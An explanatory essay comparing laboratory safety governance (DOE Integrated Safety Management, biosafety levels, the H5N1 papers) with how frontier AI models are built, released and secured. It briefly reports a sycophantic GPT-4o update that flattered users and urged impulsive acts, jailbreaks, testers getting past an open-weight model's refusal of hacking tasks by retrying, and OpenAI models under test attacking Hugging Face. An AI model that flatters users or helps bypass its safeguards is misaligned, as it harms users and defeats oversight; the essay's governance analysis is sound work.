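# Laboratory safety governance and frontier AI: where the comparison holds and where it breaks

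## What is laboratory hazard governance, and why compare AI developers with laboratories?

Laboratory hazard governance is the set of rules, roles and checks a research institution uses to keep its experiments from harming workers, the public and the environment. Two well-documented American examples are the safety system of the national laboratories, which contractors run for the US Department of Energy, and the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle microorganisms.

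Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. People often call these companies "labs" and urge them to adopt laboratory safety practices. Anthropic has already modeled its AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of safeguards for its models, on the containment levels used in biology. Whether a borrowed practice works at an AI developer depends on why it works in a laboratory. Some practices would protect people in almost any organization. Others depend on facts so ordinary that laboratory staff have no reason to mention them, such as the fact that a dangerous gas is in one room and not in the next.

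### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A cylinder of poisonous gas is always a hazard, but the risk is small while it sits in a ventilated cabinet and large if it leaks in a crowded room. A control is anything that lowers the risk.

Safety specialists prefer some hazard controls to others. Berkeley Lab's *ES&H Manual* (2025), the safety handbook of a national laboratory in California, ranks eliminating the hazard or substituting a milder one first, followed by engineering controls such as ventilation, administrative controls such as training and access rules, and finally personal protective equipment. This order makes sense because the higher-ranked controls depend less on people behaving well. For example, switching to a milder gas protects everyone in the building without requiring them to remember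 anything, whereas a respirator protects only the person wearing it.

### One experiment, step by step

The Department of Energy manages safety at its laboratories through a system called Integrated Safety Management, or ISM. The department's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) divides safety work into five functions that repeat as a cycle: define the work, analyze the hazards, develop and implement controls, perform the work within those controls, and use feedback to improve. Seven principles guide the cycle. The first makes line managers, who assign and supervise the work, directly responsible for protecting workers, the public and the environment. The others call for clear roles, competent people, a fair share of resources for safety, agreed standards before work begins, controls tailored to the job, and agreed conditions for starting an operation.

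Suppose a chemist at Berkeley Lab wants to pass a toxic gas from a pressurized cylinder over a new catalyst to see whether they react. Her division has named a Project Lead, who is responsible for the safety of a group of activities and has made her the Activity Lead for this one. She first defines the work by describing the materials, the equipment and any steps that need special instructions, and by entering the building and room. A broad description is enough for low-risk work, but moderate and high-risk work calls for more detail and, where appropriate, stated limits on what the activity may include (Berkeley Lab, 2025, chapter on work planning).

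She then analyzes the hazards, largely by choosing them from a catalogue in the laboratory's planning software. The safety office (the Environment, Health and Safety Division) has already assigned every hazard in the catalogue a risk level. At level 1, the worst result of ignoring the controls is an injury that is neither serious nor disabling. Level 2 includes common solvents, corrosives and forklift driving. Level 3 covers the highest inherent risks, such as live electrical exposure, high stored energy and toxic gas. The whole activity takes the level of its worst hazard, so the chemist's experiment is level 3 even if the rest of it is routine. The software also shows her the serious hazards of other people's work in the same location. If a hazard in her work is missing from the catalogue, she must ask a safety specialist for help.

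When she sets the controls, she can switch off the recommended ones but not the compulsory ones. Because the gas is a level 3 hazard, a liaison from the safety office and a subject expert review the plan with her. They may inspect the room, and they must agree to the plan before it goes to the managers. If she edits it after they have closed their review, it becomes a draft again. A manager who rejects the plan must give a reason. More people have to agree when the hazard is greater, as this summary of Berkeley Lab's approval rules shows.

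| Who decides | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity Lead (here, the chemist) | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Project Lead | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Division Safety Coordinator | Receives notice | Receives notice or approves, as the division chooses | Approves |
| Safety office | No required review | No required review | Must concur |
| Division Director or delegate | No role | No role | Approves |

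Berkeley Lab authorizes people separately from work, so approval of an experiment does not yet allow anyone to perform it. A worker newly added to an activity starts as "not authorized to work". The Activity Lead checks their training, watches them work, and then permits them to work under supervision, unsupervised with a second person present, or alone. For a level 3 activity, the worker's own supervisor must also agree. Nobody may work alone where an accident could leave them unable to rescue themselves or call for help. Anyone who notices that a control has failed must stop at once and report it.

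In the feedback step that completes the cycle, supervisors review the work when they learn of new hazards or see that practice has drifted, drawing on incident reports, peer reviews and lessons from elsewhere. Authorizations expire and must be renewed, sooner if the work, hazards or controls change significantly.

The sponsor, the Department of Energy, takes no part in most of this. It approves the safety system as a whole, leaves individual experiments to the laboratory, and enforces safety through the contract. Under the Department of Energy's *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2024), a standard contract clause, the contractor must submit its safety system for approval and update its safety objectives every year. If the contractor leaves a breach unresolved, or causes substantial harm or imminent danger, the department's contracting officer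 may stop the work in whole or in part, and the contractor gets no extra time or money for the delay. Berkeley Lab's contract contains a clause with the same title.

The person who wants to do an experiment also writes the first account of its dangers. The safety office can withhold agreement on the worst hazards, but line managers are responsible for the decision at every level. Banks instead divide such work among the people who run the business, the people who oversee its risks, and internal auditors. The laboratory arrangement depends on activity leads understanding their part, and they do not always. Berkeley Lab's *IT WPC Activity Lead Division Self Assessment FY16* records that when assessors asked activity leads to describe their responsibilities, the answers varied widely across and within divisions.

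The federal rules around ISM are also changing. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the department released revisions or cancellations of about 58 directives in August 2026, 34 of which are in Berkeley Lab's contract. The laboratory insists that the changes do not weaken integrated safety management, and the ISM order remains in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the list of directives that bind a sister laboratory near Chicago. But the 2011 policy also expects deliberate efforts to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", and Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reported from an internal memo that the department had decided to roll that principle back to make it easier for private companies to develop advanced reactors. Anyone who proposes ISM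 as a model for AI companies is therefore proposing a system whose sponsor is itself giving up some caution for speed, at least on radiation.

### The biosafety levels

Laboratories that work with microorganisms sort their projects into four biosafety levels, each of which adds containment to the one below. The scheme comes from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The manual first appeared in 1984, and its editors stress that it is advice, not regulation. ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness agency, describes each level. Level 1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and an open bench, a sink and ordinary good practice suffice. Level 2 is for agents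 of moderate danger. Staff restrict access during the work and do anything that might splash or spray inside a ventilated safety cabinet. Level 3 is for agents that can travel through the air and kill. Workers enter through two interlocked doors, air flows only inward from clean areas, and doctors monitor the staff. Level 4 is for life-threatening agents that spread by air and have no vaccine or treatment. The laboratory occupies its own building or an isolated zone, workers use either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower before they leave. The lead scientist, the institution's biosafety professionals and its biosafety committee choose the level together, based on the planned work as well as how the agent spreads, how much of it causes infection, how many species it can infect and what medicines exist.

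### How developers make and use a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a frontier model. They gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from those examples. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The file of weights is the trained model, so anyone with a copy can run it and change it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

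A model acquires its abilities through training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, so choices about data can affect safety long before anyone uses the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to emerging evidence that developers can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities and tendencies by engineering the pre-training data. The experiments that would show how to do this well are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

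Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then shape in post-training. They may train it further on examples from one field, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as correct code. Between rounds of training they run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do, and they repeat the process until the model meets their specifications. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less has come from making models bigger. A developer can therefore make a model noticeably more capable without repeating the long pre-training stage.

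Developers next build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can add filters that block harmful requests and replies. They can also add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with much less human supervision.

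The first people to use a new model are often the developer's own staff. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, frequently before any public release. Outsiders know little about how advanced models are built and tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as a case where they know especially little. Developers release models to the public in one of two forms. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and customers reach it through a website or programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After either kind of release, developers study how people use the model, fix faults and train it further.

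AI development has many more stages than the chemist's experiment, and they overlap. The chemist's plan has a start date, a room and a last step. A model goes through research, production and sale, sometimes at different companies, and researchers in one office can experiment on the same weights that another office is using to serve customers.

### Why the comparison attracts people

Still, laboratory scientists and AI researchers both begin work whose outcome they cannot predict, so a rulebook that lists permitted steps would serve neither of them well. ISM regulates how people plan work but leaves open what they may discover. Berkeley Lab requires review even for work that is unpredictable, short-term or unusual. The biosafety manual acknowledges that no single document could identify every combination of risk and remedy, so its method centers on a new risk assessment for each project.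 A method that does not need a complete list of dangers in advance is appealing for an industry whose products change every few months.

In both settings, the experts also know more about the work than any inspector, and many of them resent rules from outside. The national laboratories' leaders helped with the directive revisions of 2026, whose stated purpose was to free scientists and engineers from "duplicative, burdensome processes". Under ISM, these experts keep authority over their own work. In exchange, they take responsibility for its safety and accept that someone else must agree before the most hazardous work begins. Advocates of safety rules for AI can hope that researchers who would fight a regulator might accept a similar arrangement. Laboratories have also had time to refine their side of it, because the department issued the forerunner of its present ISM policy in 1996.

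### The dispute over the word "labs"

Some critics object to calling AI developers "labs" at all. In *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, the user sawyer (2025) urged readers to say "AI companies" instead. Sawyer argued that the firms may once have been mainly research laboratories, but they now sell software to hundreds of millions of users, raise tens of billions of dollars from investors and employ lobbyists to influence the regulation of their own work. Calling them labs, in sawyer's view, makes them sound like harmless groups pursuing knowledge. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) made a similar complaint in *You don't have to tell them "labs"*. He thinks a firm hiring "Growth Account Executives" is a company, and that the word "labs" borrows the prestige of Bell Labs, the telephone company's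 famous research arm, and projects "a kind of innocence".

American workplace law also separates research from production, for practical reasons. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* defines a laboratory as a workplace that uses relatively small quantities of hazardous chemicals "on a non-production basis". One person must be able to handle the containers easily and safely. If a laboratory makes a chemical for commercial sale, even in small amounts, that work falls under other rules, as OSHA's *Hospitals eTool* explains. The standard doesn't govern AI, but it shows that regulators treat research and production as different activities that need different protections, even when both take place in the same room. It also gives the critics a better argument than the one about innocence. If most of what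 an AI company does is production, laboratory rules may be wrong for most of its work.

These companies nonetheless do major research, as both critics grant. sawyer accepts that many AI companies contain labs and that many employees could correctly say they work in one. Sloan agrees, though he doubts that any of these labs is as far from practical concerns as Bell Labs was, and he allows that the secretive start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI) may be purely a lab. The research is also of high quality. In 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medalist. This was exploratory work whose success was not assured.

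The critics are right that "company" or "developer" describes these firms as a whole more accurately than "laboratory". This does not rule out the comparison, because a company that contains a research laboratory may still need laboratory rules for that part. Changing the name also does not settle which of the company's activities a given rule would suit.

### When a difference matters

A difference between AI and laboratory science will cause a safety practice borrowed from laboratories to fail only if the practice relies on a feature that AI lacks. AI is software, it spreads quickly, private firms build it, and its uses are nearly unlimited, but none of these differences alone shows that a particular practice will fail.

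"AI is software" is a good objection to copying some laboratory practices but not others. Inward airflow at biosafety level 3 works because the agent drifts through the air of a room. Model weights don't, so that control would have nothing to act on. Berkeley Lab's rule that late changes to a plan send it back to draft works because somebody has the authority to withhold approval. The rule would work as well for a training run as for a gas cylinder, provided that the AI company gave somebody that authority.

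Research on comparisons between AI and nuclear technology supports this way of reasoning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and their control. Critics often dismiss such lessons because they consider the two fields too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, and is largely in private hands. Hatz found that much of the literature survives this criticism because it does not propose copying nuclear institutions wholesale. Some works used concepts such as deterrence to state more exactly how rivalry over AI would differ. Others used the boldness of early plans for international control of atomic energy to widen the range of proposals that people would discuss. A third group looked for warnings,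 and here the differences were useful, because explaining why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI also explains something about AI.

One of Hatz's examples is the proposal by several authors to control advanced computer chips in the way that nuclear non-proliferation, which depends heavily on such control, restricts uranium and plutonium. The comparison partly holds, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and controlling them may no longer contain the danger once a developer has released a model's weights, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology. Those who recognized these differences kept the idea of controlling a scarce input but dropped the assumption that this alone would be enough.

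Hatz's review supports a method but does not assess laboratories, since the works in it mostly concern weapons, treaties and power plants. Applying the method requires knowing what a control relied on, which its designers may never have written down. For example, Berkeley Lab's system relies on the chemist to pick her own hazards from the catalogue. The manual does not say why this is reasonable, but part of the reason must be that she will be standing next to the cylinder and could be hurt herself. If she were not in the room, the form would be the same, but there would be less reason to believe what she writes on it.

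Four such features, some written down and some not, do much of the work in laboratory hazard governance:

1. The hazard is tied to a place, so that walls, airflow and distance can contain it.
2. People know the hazard before the work starts, well enough to classify it and choose controls.
3. Those who create the hazard bear part of the harm if something goes wrong.
4. Someone who oversees the work, usually its sponsor, is able to stop it.

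## Where does the harm arise: in the laboratory or after release?

The chemist at Berkeley Lab has to list a building and a room in her plan, and much of what protects other people from her gas depends on that location. Gas thins as it mixes with air, and radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a worker who steps back from one meter to three receives a ninth of the dose in the same time. A ventilated cabinet or a lead shield puts a barrier between the hazard and the people near it. Inventory limits restrict how much of a substance a room may hold. If these measures fail, people evacuate, which works because the danger zone is limited in size and they can walk out of it.

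The quantity of hazardous material in a laboratory limits the harm an accident can cause. Before an experiment starts, a safety specialist can assume the worst case, in which a whole gas cylinder empties at once while the building is full. The result could be terrible for the people inside, but the cylinder cannot release more gas than it holds, and the gas becomes less dangerous as it spreads. Laboratories keep the potential harm low by working with small quantities, which is part of OSHA's definition of a laboratory. Quantity also limits the harm from a chemical plant, but a plant holds tonnes of material, so an accident can kill people across a town. The harm from pathogens is harder to limit this way, because an escaped virus can multiply in the people it infects.

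Model weights have no such cap, because anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly and cheaply. Distance gives no protection from a model that people reach over the internet. Developers also want their models to spread, since that is how they earn money, whereas a laboratory tries to keep its gas in the cylinder. ChatGPT had 500 million active users in the spring of 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). A fault in a model with that many users reaches all of them at about the same time.

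Users also do things with a model that its maker never planned. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the surrounding software. It adds that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The chemist has an easier task, because she knows who will use her cylinder and for what.

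### A rare failure at large scale

Suppose that a safeguard on a hosted model fails once in every ten million requests and that the model receives a billion requests a day (both numbers are invented). The safeguard then fails 100 times a day. If a fume hood, the ventilated cabinet in which chemists handle vapors, also failed once in every ten million uses, a group that used it ten times a day would wait an average of a million days, or more than 2,700 years, for a failure. To make the safeguard's failures equally rare, the developer would have to cut its failure rate to one in a million billion requests.

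Most of the 100 daily failures would hurt nobody. Many forbidden questions come from curious people, and an answer alone is rarely enough to do damage. If one failure in a thousand (again an invented figure) gave real help to someone able and willing to cause serious harm, this would happen once every ten days. The true share could be far smaller or larger, and knowing the number of failures is not enough to estimate it.

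The example also leaves out deliberate attacks on AI safeguards, because it treats failures as independent accidents, like a fan wearing out. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards, can reuse it and post it for others, and the failure rate the developer measured last week no longer holds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, any developer whose model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons should therefore show that its safeguards are hard to get around reliably and for long.

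A mistake in setting up a safeguard multiplies in the same way. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The danger was probably lower because the users were contractors rather than the general public. Still, the mistake affected millions of chats, whereas a fume hood left unplugged for the same eleven months would have endangered only one room.

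### Hosted models after release

The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. After watching early use over the weekend, OpenAI concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

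In OpenAI's review before launch, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so the same preference for agreeable answers made the trial look successful.

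An AI developer can withdraw a faulty model after release, whereas laboratory staff can close a valve and clear the room but cannot recover gas that has already escaped. OpenAI replaced one faulty model everywhere within about five days of its first release. The rollback did not undo what users had done on the model's advice in the meantime, and it came quickly because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation. A developer would need longer to notice a harm that builds slowly or that users have reason to hide.

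Detecting hidden misuse requires monitoring, which a company can do when it hosts the model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers malicious uses of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case, the company disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that Anthropic discovered and stopped one hacking operation, GTG-1002, only because the hackers used a proprietary model whose activity the company could see. These examples show that monitoring can work, but not how often it does, because a company can only report the misuse it finds.

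A developer can also acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The hosted model's provider can close the accounts involved but cannot withdraw the new model.

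### Nobody can recall open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the ability to monitor, patch or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes these options as "lost permanently". People who hold a copy can pass it on and remove its safeguards, and they can often easily reverse the training that makes it decline harmful requests. In the institute's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

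This permanence is also one reason people want open models. AISI lists among their benefits that no provider can change or retire a model its users depend on, and that users' data can stay on their own computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal.

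Defenders use open models too. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used one to help protect itself against an attack. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the attack came from OpenAI models under test. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also cited in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Delangue's example is weaker support than it seems, since few hospitals have the staff of an AI platform.

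The danger of an open release depends on what the model can do, and the best open models are not far behind the best proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

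Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 standard tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to the real gap in ability. For hacking, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI measured four to seven months for models released earlier that year, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Overall, the lag is about half a year for hacking, with a wider range for general ability.

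Models half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag also limits what one careful company can achieve, because after it detects and blocks a dangerous use of its hosted model, a comparable ability may appear within months in a model that nobody can monitor. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best hosted models. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

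Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, argues that software spreads like knowledge and that a person planning an attack will ignore rules about models anyway. But a biological weapon also requires DNA synthesis machines and a substantial laboratory. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and make laboratories that rent out automated equipment check who their customers are. On this view, even a hazard that anyone can copy may have to pass through a particular place before it hurts people, and controls on that place would work.

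That is persuasive for biology, but it helps much less with hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer and a network connection. The essay also expressed doubt that chatbots added much to what an internet search could provide, but its evidence came from models almost three years older than today's. Screening DNA orders makes sense whether or not developers restrict their models, and the essay gives no strong reason to do only one.

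### Stolen weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer loses control of the model much as it would after an open release. The thief can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copy. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer should show that neither use of its products nor theft of its model's weights would make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic (2026) has also proposed rules that would classify the unauthorized removal of weights as a critical safety incident.

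A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so fewer people can misuse it than after an open release. But the stolen model may be the newest one, perhaps one not yet released, and in that case defenders get no time to prepare. They may not even learn of the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a laboratory's stock check would reveal a missing vial.

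The leading developers are not well protected against governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026 that places both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 keeps out criminal groups, and only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers who work for a state. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had itself written that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could meet that standard. Anthropic's policy recommends security of roughly level 4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons.

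### Approval, monitoring and access

Berkeley Lab puts its main approval before the work because most of the danger arises during the work. Once the chemist has finished and the cylinder is back in storage, little remains to monitor. With a released model, exposure starts roughly when the approval process ends. OpenAI reviewed and approved the GPT-4o update, and recognized the model's sycophancy only after release. It has since added tests that should catch that fault next time, but concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything. Approval of a hosted model therefore cannot replace monitoring after release. Berkeley Lab's rule that authorizations expire and need renewal is a closer precedent, because it allows for what people learn after the first approval.

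Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use them or take them back, so the decision to publish has to meet a higher standard. A company might reasonably release a hosted model despite some doubts because it can fix mistakes later, but the same doubts should count for more against publishing the weights. A developer can reduce these doubts by hosting the model first and learning from how people use it, if it allows enough time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which left very little time to act on any problems found in between. In that interval, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which rated the model well below the best hosted ones at hacking but found that its safeguards did not stop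 it from attempting attacks.

Laboratory controls that rely on place fare differently when the hazard is a file:

| Laboratory control | Why it works in a laboratory | What happens to it with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The hazard weakens as it spreads | Loses its force, because every copy is as capable as the original |
| Walls and airflow | The hazard moves through physical space | Survive before release as isolated networks and weight security |
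| Inventory limits | An accident cannot release more than the room holds | Lose their force for the file, though a hosted model's provider can limit users and requests |
| Stock checks | A missing item leaves a gap | Lose their force, and developers must watch for copying instead |
| Evacuation | The danger zone has an edge | Loses its force, though a provider can withdraw a hosted model |
| Locked storage and named users | Few people need access | Survive as access control |

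Access control still applies to AI models before release because few people need to handle the weights, just as few people need to handle a dangerous substance. Berkeley Lab's practice of authorizing people separately from the work carries over directly. An engineer may be allowed to work on a model but not to copy its weights or switch off its filters. For models that could largely automate AI research, Anthropic recommends going further than most laboratories do, with controls strong enough to stop even malicious insiders. These would apply to the company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive.

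## Is research on dangerous pathogens an exception?

Pathogens are a counterexample to the idea that laboratory hazards stay local, because an escaped virus, unlike leaked gas, can multiply. Biologists still work with such viruses. If their controls are effective, AI developers could borrow more from laboratories than the contrast between gas and model weights suggests.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, less than a year after the last natural case, in Somalia. She worked one floor above a laboratory where researchers handled the virus, though she did not handle it herself. She died the next month. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably traveled up a duct between the floors. The safety authorities prosecuted the university, but the court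 acquitted it, and nobody has established the route for certain. The outbreak ended with two cases because health officials quickly traced, vaccinated and isolated the people Parker had met.

The smallpox virus escaped the laboratory, but the laboratory's location still mattered. Parker probably caught the disease because she worked nearby. Once doctors recognized it, officials knew where to look for the source, whom to trace and which vaccine to use. A developer that loses a copy of a model's weights has no such list of contacts to trace.

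### How often pathogens infect people or escape

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched an index of medical journals, two biosafety databases and an outbreak-reporting service. They found 309 people who had caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died. Half had caught the same type of *Salmonella*, a bacterium in the second-lowest of four risk groups. Procedural mistakes, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

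The team also counted 16 accidental escapes, and in 12 of these the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier. Six of the 16 caused no known infections. The virus behind SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped three times. One person fell ill in Singapore and one in Taiwan in 2003. In Beijing in 2004, 11 people fell ill and 747 were exposed.

The largest escape came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where workers had used expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in the review. Brucellosis rarely passes from one person to another, so few of them would have caught it that way. The factory was producing vaccine in bulk, and the bacteria drifted out with its exhaust air, much as gas leaks from a chemical plant. In Beijing, people infected one another, but the outbreak stayed small because health officials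 isolated patients and their contacts.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Few countries require anyone to report laboratory accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Doctors can also mistake a laboratory infection for one the patient caught elsewhere. Nine online reports account for 166 of the 309 infections, so a few unpublished incidents could change the total considerably. The United States accounts for 238, probably because more is reported there rather than because safety is worse. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain the whole increase, so much of it must come from finding more reports. Neither count gives a rate, because nobody knows how much laboratory work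 went on without incident.

American reporting rules also have gaps. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the institutions it supports to report serious accidents, but its rules cover only research with engineered genetic material. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published for comment in August would extend them to biomedical laboratory research with any known or potential biohazard.

These figures make pathogens a partial exception to the rule that laboratory hazards are local. Containment lowers the chance that a contagious agent escapes but does not limit the harm if one does. Network isolation and weight security at an AI developer have the same limitation. Biologists, however, have a second defense, because an outbreak takes days or weeks to grow and health officials can interrupt it by isolating people. Copying a model file takes much less time, and no symptoms show who has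 a copy.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Research results can be dangerous even when the pathogen stays in the laboratory. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 seldom passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health agencies should watch for. NIH had helped fund both projects.

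Both teams kept their viruses in high-containment laboratories, but the dispute was about their papers. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. Those who favored full publication replied that health agencies could not look for mutations they had never seen. As a compromise, officials considered sending the details only to scientists who needed them, but found no practical way to decide who qualified and keep the information from spreading.

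In January 2012 the leading H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused this work to allow time for debate. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported at the time that they resumed about a year later, shortly before the government issued new rules. Meanwhile, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared in full by the summer of 2012. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export license before sending his manuscript abroad.

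Publishing such a paper resembles publishing a model's weights, because in both cases the people responsible for containment choose to end it. But a reader of the H5N1 papers still needed a virus, a laboratory and considerable skill, while someone who downloads open weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it. The case for review before release is therefore at least as strong for AI as it was for bird flu.

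The dispute also showed the problem with late review. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his at a scientific conference. Because two teams had reached similar results independently, suppressing one paper would have achieved little.

### How US policy reviews risky research

Since then, American policy has tried to move the review earlier, to when scientists apply for funding. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of government-funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. "Dual use research of concern" is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. A related term, "gain-of-function research", refers to experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Many are harmless, and the controversy is about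 those that make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2014 the government paused its funding for some of these, on flu and two coronavirus diseases, and lifted the pause in 2017 after writing a review procedure.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the separate rules into two categories. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, a project could fall into the first category if it combined an agent on one list with an expected outcome on another. The researcher had to flag the project, and the agency funding it decided whether it belonged there. The second category covered pathogens that research might make more capable of causing a pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the earlier rules, gave the policy an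 A minus but regretted that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects.

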